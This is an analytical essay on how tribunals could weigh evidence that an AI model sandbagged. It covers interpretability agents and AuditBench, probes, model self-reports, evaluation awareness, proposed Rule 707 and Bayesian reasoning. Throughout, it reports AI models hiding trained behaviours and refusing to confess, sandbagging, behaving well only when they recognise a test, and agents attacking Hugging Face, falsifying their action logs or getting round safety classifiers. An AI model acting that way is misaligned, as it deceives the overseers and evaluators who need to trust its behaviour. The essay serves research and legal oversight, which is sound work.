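An examiner with the right weights and a complete custody record still needs time. A blind test on several hundred models could take a human team more than a decade. Researchers have begun to give this sort of work to interpretability agents, which are language models that investigate other models. An agent could finish such a test much sooner, so a tribunal might learn the agent's error rate before relying on it.

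### How an agent investigates a model

A person gives the agent a set of tools and a task, such as finding out whether a model has a hidden behaviour. The agent writes down a hypothesis and calls a tool to test it. It might question the model, run a probe, or steer the model and compare its answers with those it gives without steering. Software runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the agent reads before choosing its next step. When its budget runs out, the agent writes a report.

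In 2025, Anthropic researchers built agents of this kind and tested them on the auditing game that the company had earlier given to four human teams, three of which had found the model's hidden objective. An agent can play the game repeatedly because it starts afresh each time, whereas people know the answer after the first round. One model is too few for comparing tools, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*.

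### Did internal tools help?

The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

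The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each target model in each set-up, or 11,648 in total.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%, and none of them examined the target's internals. Each used a second model to write many varied prompts. The most successful tool had the target continue raw text outside the chat format, and the continuations sometimes revealed information that the target concealed when answering as an assistant.

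Five "white-box" tools used the target's internals. Two steered the target, one applied a sparse autoencoder, and one read the target's next-word prediction partway through the network. The fifth, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe activations in words. The tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| Training of the target | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
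|---|---|
| Documents, weaker training against confession | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Conversations, weaker training against confession | About the same |
| Documents, stronger training against confession | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations, stronger training against confession | 3.8 points lower |

The gains in the first row were large for some behaviours. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. It succeeded more often with the activation oracle (14 of 16), but more often still with each of two text-only tools (15 of 16).

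Hollinsworth and colleagues cite AuditBench as a case where white-box methods failed to help an auditing agent. That description is a little too strong given the first row, but fair for the models that hid their behaviour best.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent could fail to use the right clue even when a tool produced it. In a model that cheated at coding problems by hardcoding the answers to tests, the sparse autoencoder identified features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering a model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them.

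These results are weaker evidence about M than they appear. The model reveals all 14 behaviours in its written output when asked the right question, which favours tools that ask many questions. None of the 14 is sandbagging, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that in an earlier auditing game, access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify sandbagging models. They also didn't give the agent a lie-detection probe like the one M's regulator used. Haiku 4.5 is no longer a strong model, so a current one might use the same tools better.

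For a tribunal, the more serious gap is that every AuditBench model had a defect, so the study can't show how often the agent would report a defect in a model without one. The study also counted a run as a success if one guess in ten was right. That standard suits an investigator looking for ideas, but a court would give little weight to an expert's testimony that M had one of ten defects.

### Oaths, inventions and repeat runs

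An AI agent doesn't face the risk of prosecution or a ruined career that a human expert faces for lying under oath. Under cross-examination, it would answer every question fluently, but its account of why it reached a conclusion could be as wrong as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds.

It is better to examine the log, which can contain every tool call, every result and every hypothesis the agent dropped. M's developer could also restart the agent halfway through its investigation with a different threshold and see whether the conclusion changed, which no lawyer can do with a human examiner. These checks work only if the regulator kept the logs of all its runs, including the ones that found nothing.

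A log also lets anyone detect a reported experiment that never took place, by comparing the report with the tool results. It is much less useful for catching a misreading of a real result, which takes someone who understands the evidence. In AuditBench, the agent saw summaries that clearly described a model growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and mistook this for flattery.

An AI system's answers can also vary between runs. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case about a trust, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculation of damages and couldn't remember what he had typed. The court itself tried Copilot and got a different figure each time, according to meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules. The court did not trust the expert's figures.

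With an agent, repetition is cheap enough to measure the variation. Suppose that an agent accuses a sandbagging model in half of its runs and an honest model in 5% of them. If the regulator ran it 16 times and relied on any single accusation, it would accuse

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$$

of honest models. If it required at least four accusations in 16 runs, it would catch about 99% of the sandbagging models and accuse only 0.7% of the honest ones. The regulator would have to fix that number before the first run. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. An agent that mistakes caution about weapons for sandbagging may well make the same mistake 16 times.

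The hardest problem is where the agent comes from. The companies that build the best agents are also the likely defendants, or their competitors. One of AuditBench's planted behaviours was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model, and none of the white-box tools helped. An examiner with a similar bias towards its maker's models could be just as hard to expose. Even an unbiased agent might share M's blind spots if it was built from M or trained on much the same data. A tribunal could use agents from two unrelated companies, though both may have been trained on similar text.

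### The story of Rule 707

American federal courts have no rule written for AI examiners. Rule 702 sets reliability requirements for expert witnesses. If M's regulator filed an AI agent's report through a technician who had only started the program, no expert would be testifying, and it isn't clear that Rule 702 would apply.

Proposed Rule 707 would extend the requirements for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. If Rule 702 would cover the same evidence from a witness, a judge could admit it "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). The draft exempts simple scientific instruments.

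The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing the draft for comment. The advisory committee voted 8–1 for publication on 2 May 2025, with the Department of Justice against, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Standing Committee, which supervises the drafters, agreed in June, and public comment ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

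In November 2025 the drafters tentatively added several passages to the note that would accompany the rule. In one, they suggest telling jurors that machine output can be wrong, and not to assume it is reliable or unreliable because a machine produced it. In another, they predict that parties will find the standards hard, and sometimes impossible, to meet without an expert. Under a third, judges should usually exclude results from systems whose results nobody can explain, but the party offering them may overcome the problem by showing how the machine was trained and that validation studies found a low error rate. An AI examiner would probably have to rely on that exception.

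Legal scholars disagree about whether testing can replace explanation, and the committee's 2026 papers summarise both sides. Feigenson and Carney think that good independent tests should be enough. They borrow a comparison between an aircraft that has made 100 safe flights and an untried one with a detailed account of why it is safe. Jurs and DeVito would exclude a neural network's conclusion if the judge can't trace how the network reached it. They describe a program that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the photographs. A test with varied backgrounds would have exposed that flaw, which supports Feigenson and Carney. But someone has to think of varying the background, and nobody yet knows the equivalent test for uninstructed sandbagging.

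The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Many critics thought the rule was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the rule, read literally, would treat a computer printout as machine-generated evidence. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, doubted that courts would confine the rule to output that resembles human thinking. Testimony in the hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) called the rule unnecessary, since hardly anyone would risk offering such evidence without an expert.

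Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department sent a 13-page letter of opposition. On the other side, some litigators warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value. Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth proposed covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead. That wording would suit M's case because it would cover an agent's opinion that M sandbagged but not a plain recording of M's activations.

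On 7 May 2026 the committee put off a decision while it studied a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and organised a symposium (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*). In June the Standing Committee sent the rule back for revision and further study. The discussion with technical experts and practitioners was set for 15 October (LexVisio, 2026, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*), and its agenda included whether the rule was needed (Lawyers for Civil Justice, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

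Until that changes, according to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party can usually offer AI output after showing only relevance and authenticity. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman had mailed herself an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, and traced it to the defendant's home. She couldn't explain how it worked, but she had tried it once before, and an appeals court held that this was enough. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, comments that only the low standard for authentication makes this possible. An agent's opinion about M's intentions is harder to check than an AirTag's location.

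### When M speaks about itself

An examining agent reports on another model, and a second examiner can repeat its experiments. M's own statements are a different kind of evidence. If the developer asks M whether it failed on purpose and the answer is no, training may have taught M to give that answer.

*Who Put the I in AI?* traces the origin of such answers, using statements about consciousness. The final version of OLMo 2, a small open model, denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question. When told to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. The phrase "as an AI language model" does not appear in the 383 billion tokens of one large dataset used for initial training. It appears about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the curated conversations that taught OLMo 2 to act as an assistant. The people who choose preferred answers in this kind of training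 can't see a model's inner states, so they can't correct an answer that misreports one. The paper concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained claim to have it.

*Who Put the I in AI?* proposes three conditions for counting a self-report as evidence. First, rewording the question must not change the answer, even if the new wording assumes the opposite. Second, the word "I" must refer to the system that is speaking. Third, if training made the answer the model's default, researchers must identify the inner state independently of the report and show that changing the state changes the report.

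The last condition rules out an experiment in which M's analysts collect some confessions and some denials from M, compute the average difference in activations between the two, and steer M along that difference. M would probably confess, but the analysts would have found only what makes M confess, which may have nothing to do with why it failed the test.

They could do better by starting with a direction whose removal raises M's score on the disputed questions. They would then ask M whether it had tried its best, once with the direction in place and once without it, keeping the conversation identical. If M reported holding back only with the direction in place, that report might count as evidence. But the rise in the score would already be stronger evidence than anything M said.

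Some models can report on a planted state. In 2025 Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into the activations of large Claude models and asked what they noticed. Under favourable conditions, the models correctly reported the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false positives. A positive report therefore deserves attention, but a model that misses four in five planted states gives little reassurance when it reports nothing. These were also single concepts, which are much simpler than a plan to fail. The experiments on OLMo 2 used a model with about a billion parameters and asked about consciousness, so they don't show how M would do, but they are a reason to test M's answers in the same way.

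### Three jobs for an agent

A human expert could use an agent as a tool, then testify and answer for the result. Rule 702 already covers this. The expert would have to understand the analysis well enough to defend it. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), the court excluded an expert's testimony because he had used a commercial tool to score the importance of patents and couldn't explain how it calculated the scores. M's expert should rerun the experiments that matter and check the agent's interpretation of each. Her blind test should also cover her work with the agent, since people may stop checking an assistant that is usually right.

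The agent could instead supply leads, which a regulator can follow up without proof that the agent is reliable. The regulator needs only some evidence that the agent finds enough real problems to justify the time spent on false leads. AuditBench provides that evidence for the behaviours it covers. M's own statements could also supply leads, if M named particular questions on which it had held back and analysts could test them. Presenting a lead as proof is riskier, because an agent can test so many hypotheses that some false ones will pass by chance. The regulator should therefore repeat any promising result on questions that the agent never saw.

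An agent that acted as examiner in its own right would need far more. It would have to give one answer per model in a blind test that included several hundred honest models, as well as sandbagging models made by many methods. The agent's maker would need to have no stake in the dispute and to disclose how it trained and validated the agent, which makers of proprietary forensic tools are often reluctant to do. The agent's weights, instructions, tools and budget would have to stay as they were in the test, because changing any of them could change the error rate. AuditBench can't supply results from such a test, and its models are public, so a future agent may have read about them in training. The testers would need new models, kept secret.

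## What should a tribunal do when internal and behavioural evidence conflict?

Suppose a tested examiner has the right weights and a complete custody record, and her probe flags most of M's answers. But everything M wrote and did looks innocent. M never mentions sabotage in its reasoning, and it fails hard questions more often than easy ones, as an honest but limited model would. The internal evidence favours the regulator, and the behavioural evidence favours the developer.

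The opposite conflict can also arise, when M writes something incriminating but the probe doesn't flag it. A tribunal shouldn't treat the two cases the same way, because M may have behaved well only because it recognised the test, while a probe may fail to flag a lie because it misses most of them.

### Clean behaviour and an incriminating reading

A tribunal can combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Suppose that one in ten models like M sandbags, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a sandbagging model is only a fifth as likely as an honest one to leave such a clean record, so the record has a ratio of 0.2. For the probe, take the ratio of 31 from FAR.AI's most quoted result. The odds become

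$$\frac{1}{9} \times 0.2 \times 31 \approx 0.69,$$

or a probability of about 41%. On the clean record alone it would have been 2%. The probe has changed the picture a great deal, but the regulator would still lose on the balance of probabilities.

| Assumption | Ratio for clean behaviour | Ratio for the alarm | Probability that M sandbagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of evidence are informative. | 0.2 | 31 | 41% |
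| M recognised the tests, so its clean behaviour means nothing. | 1 | 31 | 78% |
| The probe catches only 65% of sandbagging models and clears only 65% of honest ones. | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4% |

Only the figure of 31 comes from an experiment, which was run on a different model. The parties would therefore argue mainly about whether M recognised that it was being tested and whether the probe works as well on M as it did in the laboratory.

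### Did M know that it was a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A sandbagging model that always recognises tests could have a clean test record regardless of how it behaves elsewhere.

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting files that incriminated it. The model misbehaved in none, but in over 80% it said that it seemed to be in a test. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

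Anthropic's researchers tried to find out how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the test. They chose 14 directions in its activations that seemed related to this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". They made the other four by comparing activations for paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Then they steered the model away from each direction and repeated the scenarios.

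Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention testing less often, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Steering along ten random features produced no misbehaviour, so the size of the intervention probably doesn't explain the misbehaviour. That control is weaker for the four directions from paired prompts, because the researchers did not adjust them to a standard size.

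The effect varied from one set of tests to another.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing | It misbehaved | It misbehaved with recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 opportunities for misconduct | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Opportunities for financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The older Claude Sonnet 4, without any steering, misbehaved in about 11% of the misconduct scenarios and over 40% of the research ones. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also genuinely improved.

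Anthropic gives several reasons for caution. The researchers adjusted the steering strengths by trial and error, and the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. Some of the directions might combine the idea of a test with ideas about ethics, although their labels don't suggest this. In an earlier version of the model, without steering, the activity of four of the features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. Recognising a test could also remind the model of its principles without involving any scheming.

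M never mentions a test in its transcripts, so the regulator would have to argue that M recognised the test without saying so. Anthropic has some evidence that this can happen. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and said nothing about testing. When the researchers suppressed an internal direction representing testing, the model deleted the files.

The researchers also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. If $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell_{\text{old}}$ are the two models' scores for a possible next word, the exaggerated score is

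$$\ell = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the resulting system described scenarios as tests more often, including one that Sonnet 4.5 had treated as real. Sonnet 4.5 may already have tended to recognise that scenario as a test, but too weakly for this to appear in its answer.

Later system cards describe similar difficulties. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three groups of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model often said that they were tests. The company also expected unspoken awareness of testing to be high throughout, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic ran suppression experiments again on Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor but could often distinguish them from real use without saying so, according to a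 passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models. Its internal representations also seemed to largely separate tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

These cards all come from one developer, and the suppression results for Sonnet 4.5 concern misconduct, not hidden ability. The cards make it plausible that M recognised its tests, but they are far from showing that M failed them on purpose, since an honest model can recognise a test and still do its best.

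The tribunal may also be unsure whether M recognised the tests. Suppose that honest models always leave a clean record, and that sandbagging models do so if they recognise the tests and 20% of the time if they don't. If $r$ is the chance that a sandbagging M would recognise them, the ratio for clean behaviour is

$$r + 0.2(1-r).$$

At $r = 0.5$ the ratio is 0.6, and the probability that M sandbagged is 67%.

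M's regulator could repeat Anthropic's experiment on the dangerous-capability test itself. If suppressing M's recognition of tests raised its score sharply, and the usual steering controls did not, the regulator would have evidence for both parts of the EU Code's wording, detection and underperformance. If the score didn't rise, the analysts might have suppressed the wrong directions. They could first practise on models like those Hua and colleagues trained to act differently under evaluation, because the difference is known to exist there.

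### When multiplying goes wrong

Multiplying 0.2 by 31 is correct only if the clean record and the alarm are independent once we know whether the model sandbags. Write $B$ for the clean record, $I$ for the alarm, $S$ for a sandbagging model and $H$ for an honest one. The rule that always holds is

$$\frac{P(B, I \mid S)}{P(B, I \mid H)} = \frac{P(B \mid S)}{P(B \mid H)} \times \frac{P(I \mid B, S)}{P(I \mid B, H)}.$$

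The last fraction is the probe's ratio among models that already have clean records, which may differ from its ratio among all models.

The difference could be large for M. AISI and FAR.AI both tested their probes on lies that were evident from the model's written reasoning, but M's reasoning shows no sign of lying. Suppose that 80% of sandbagging models leave an incriminating record, and that a probe catches half of these but none of the 20% with clean records. The probe would detect 40% of sandbagging models overall, yet any alarm about a model with a clean record would be false.

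Evaluation awareness can make the two kinds of evidence dependent in another way. The regulator reaches 78% by arguing that M recognised the tests, so its clean behaviour should be given no weight, while the alarm keeps its likelihood ratio of 31. But recognising a test might itself trigger the probe. If the probe flagged 30% of honest models that recognise a test, instead of 3%, its ratio would fall to about 3 and the probability to 26%. The regulator should therefore run the probe on harmless tests that M recognises and tries to pass.

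Dependence can also make agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose M's reasoning did mention failing on purpose, which the tribunal gives a ratio of 5, and the probe also raised an alarm. Multiplying 5 by the alarm's ratio of 31 raises the probability to 95%. If the probe had reacted only to those words, the alarm would add nothing and the probability should be 36%.

A tribunal can apply this point without doing these calculations, by asking the expert for the probe's error rates on models that behaved as M did. If she has none, it can treat the published ratio with suspicion.

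### Harmful behaviour and an innocent reading

An innocent reading is no defence under a rule that concerns only what happened, but it could matter under the rule against sandbagging. Suppose M wrote that it should fail in order to avoid restrictions, and the tribunal gives this statement a likelihood ratio of 20. This raises the probability that M sandbagged from 10% to 69%. The developer then offers evidence from a probe that did not flag sandbagging. The probability would fall to 12% if the probe worked as well on M as on FAR.AI's bird-labs organism, to 58% if it matched its median performance across FAR.AI's eight organisms, and to 68% if it worked only as well as on the organism that sandbags on maths, which is the closest to M.

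Internal evidence that a model did not sandbag is much stronger if it identifies another cause of the low score, such as a software bug found by replaying the test. A probe that detects no sandbagging can't explain the score. The model's incriminating words could also be misleading, since one of AISI's ordinary models falsely confessed to sandbagging.

A recent incident shows how much investigators can learn about motive from behaviour. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the test's automatic scorer, not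 to steal the answers.

The investigators relied mainly on over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning, so they didn't have to depend on one confession. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for legitimate solutions. They had also worked out how to produce the expected answers, but thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Information about the scorer was therefore more useful to them than another copy of the answers. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up this check. Even if the agents were wrong about it, the inference about their motive still holds, because motive depends on what they believed.

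Written reasoning is better evidence when the writer isn't trying to mislead the reader. The agents did a lot of research into how to falsify the records of their actions, but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning. A model that expected investigators to read its reasoning might behave differently.

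METR's evidence had other limits. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although the ones the investigators found were small experiments. Three people couldn't read all the text, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, which could make its motives look too innocent. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what its report notes.

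Even with these limits, a tribunal would have good reason to prefer such a record to a probe that detected nothing. The significance of the agents' motive also depends on the rule. Wanting to understand the scorer would be no excuse under a rule against unauthorised access, and it would be more damaging than wanting the answers under a rule against deceiving evaluators.

Developers draw similar conclusions about their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The company judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. A tribunal should ask to see the transcripts before accepting a developer's account of its model's motives.

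### Does the law need an inner state at all?

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts use legal intent to decide which promises bind people and who deserves blame, and that it has never been a simple report of somebody's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to believe he was serious. Criminal courts ordinarily infer intent from circumstances, and they can convict companies, which have no minds. By this reasoning, a tribunal could treat M's conduct as intentional without examining its activations.

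Other researchers have proposed ways to assess intent from observable behaviour. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) scores a system's behaviour from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, then averages the scores. It estimates 3.0 for a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts, which puts it in the second-highest of five levels. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses observable goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, so that courts can trace harm to the people who built, deployed or used a system.

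These methods have trouble with M because successful sandbagging looks like inability. A model that hid its purpose well would score low for purpose on the test it was sabotaging. Chiappetta and Mahari describe their method as unvalidated and warn that systems could game it. The reasoning in *Lucy* might even help M's developer, since a reasonable observer would have concluded from M's wrong answers that it couldn't do the tasks.

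A supporter of the functional view could reply that the tribunal should look at more of M's behaviour. If M fails a question in the official test but answers it correctly when it appears in a student's homework, the contrast is evidence of hidden ability, and finding it requires no probe. Investigators should look for such contrasts, but they may not find one if M also detects that the homework is a test.

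The functional view still allows internal evidence, because a court that infers intent from circumstances could count M's activations among those circumstances. Gervais and Nay give a good reason not to require internal evidence in every case, but their argument doesn't settle what a court should do when outward conduct fits both explanations.

### Could internal evidence be enough?

A cautious tribunal could use internal evidence to corroborate a breach finding, but never as the sole basis for one. This would protect M's developer from a finding based only on a probe that reacts to the subject of weapons. It would also reward good concealment, because a developer whose model left no outward trace could never lose, however accurate probes became.

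The rule also needs a strict definition of corroboration. A second probe trained on the same instructed failures would probably share the first one's mistakes. Proof that M recognised its tests wouldn't be enough, because honest models recognise tests too. Much better evidence would be records showing that training had rewarded low scores on these tests, or a correct answer in ordinary use to a question that M had failed in the official test.

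The argument for letting internal evidence suffice is strongest when the outputs are identical. Lee and colleagues note that two models can behave the same way through radically different mechanisms. Suppose two models both reply that they don't know how to make a certain toxin, one because it lacks the knowledge and the other because it is hiding it. If their replies are identical in every test, no transcript can show which model is hiding the knowledge, and a rule requiring behavioural corroboration would protect both developers equally.

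But an error in the internal reading is also hardest to detect there, because no behaviour could contradict it. The outcome would depend on the prior probability and the probe's likelihood ratio. Raising a 10% prior to 95% requires a likelihood ratio of 171, over five times FAR.AI's best figure. Lee and colleagues accept that interpretability must produce falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims before it can serve as a form of evaluation, and they think many current claims fall short.

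A tribunal could require the regulator to make a successful prediction from the internal evidence. Before seeing the result, the regulator might predict that suppressing a particular direction will raise M's score on a sealed set of questions from 20% to at least 60%, and that suppressing unrelated directions will not. Anyone with the correct answers could then check M's new ones. This would let the tribunal act on hidden ability that leaves no trace in ordinary transcripts, without having to trust a probe's label. However, the test would show more clearly that M had the ability than that it was hidden on purpose, because caution from safety training could also have kept M's score down.

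### A lower threshold for an inquiry

Evidence too weak for a breach finding may still justify an investigation, because the two decisions have different costs if they are wrong. Let $W$ be the cost of acting against an honest developer, $F$ the cost of failing to act when the model does sandbag, and $p$ the probability that it does. Acting is worthwhile when $pF > (1-p)W$, which means

$$p > \frac{W}{W + F}.$$

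If an unnecessary inquiry does one-ninth as much harm as missing a sandbagging model, the threshold for opening an inquiry is 10%. If a false breach finding does nine times as much harm as missing a sandbagging model, the threshold for finding a breach is 90%. At 41%, M would face an inquiry but not a breach finding, and at 4% it would face neither. Tribunals apply a legal standard of proof instead of calculating harms, but the formula shows why a regulator should need less evidence to open an inquiry than to impose a fine.

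| Rule for a breach finding | Result for M, with a clean record and a probe alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour prevails over internal evidence. | No breach. | A model that recognises tests can escape. |
| Combine all the evidence on the balance of probabilities. | Breach at 78%, but not at 41% or 4%. | Nobody has measured the necessary ratios on models like M. |
| Internal evidence needs independent corroboration. | No breach unless the regulator finds something else, such as revealing training records. | A model that leaves no other trace can escape. |
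| Internal evidence needs corroboration or a successful prediction. | A breach is possible if M's score rises as predicted. | A higher score may reveal caution and not sabotage. |

The last rule seems best for current methods, provided that a probe alarm can open an inquiry without either addition. The regulator could then look for the missing evidence, and M's developer would not lose on the alarm alone.

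The Decoder summarises questions that METR has proposed for inquiries after AI incidents, several of which would suit M. Investigators would ask how the model's reasoning developed, whether it took active steps to deceive people, whether its behaviour could be traced to particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned remedy dealt with the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

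The regulator should run the probe again on new questions, with the threshold already fixed, and give the tribunal both results rather than only the score that opened the inquiry. If it screened 50 models and investigated the one with the highest probe score, that score would probably be high partly by chance.
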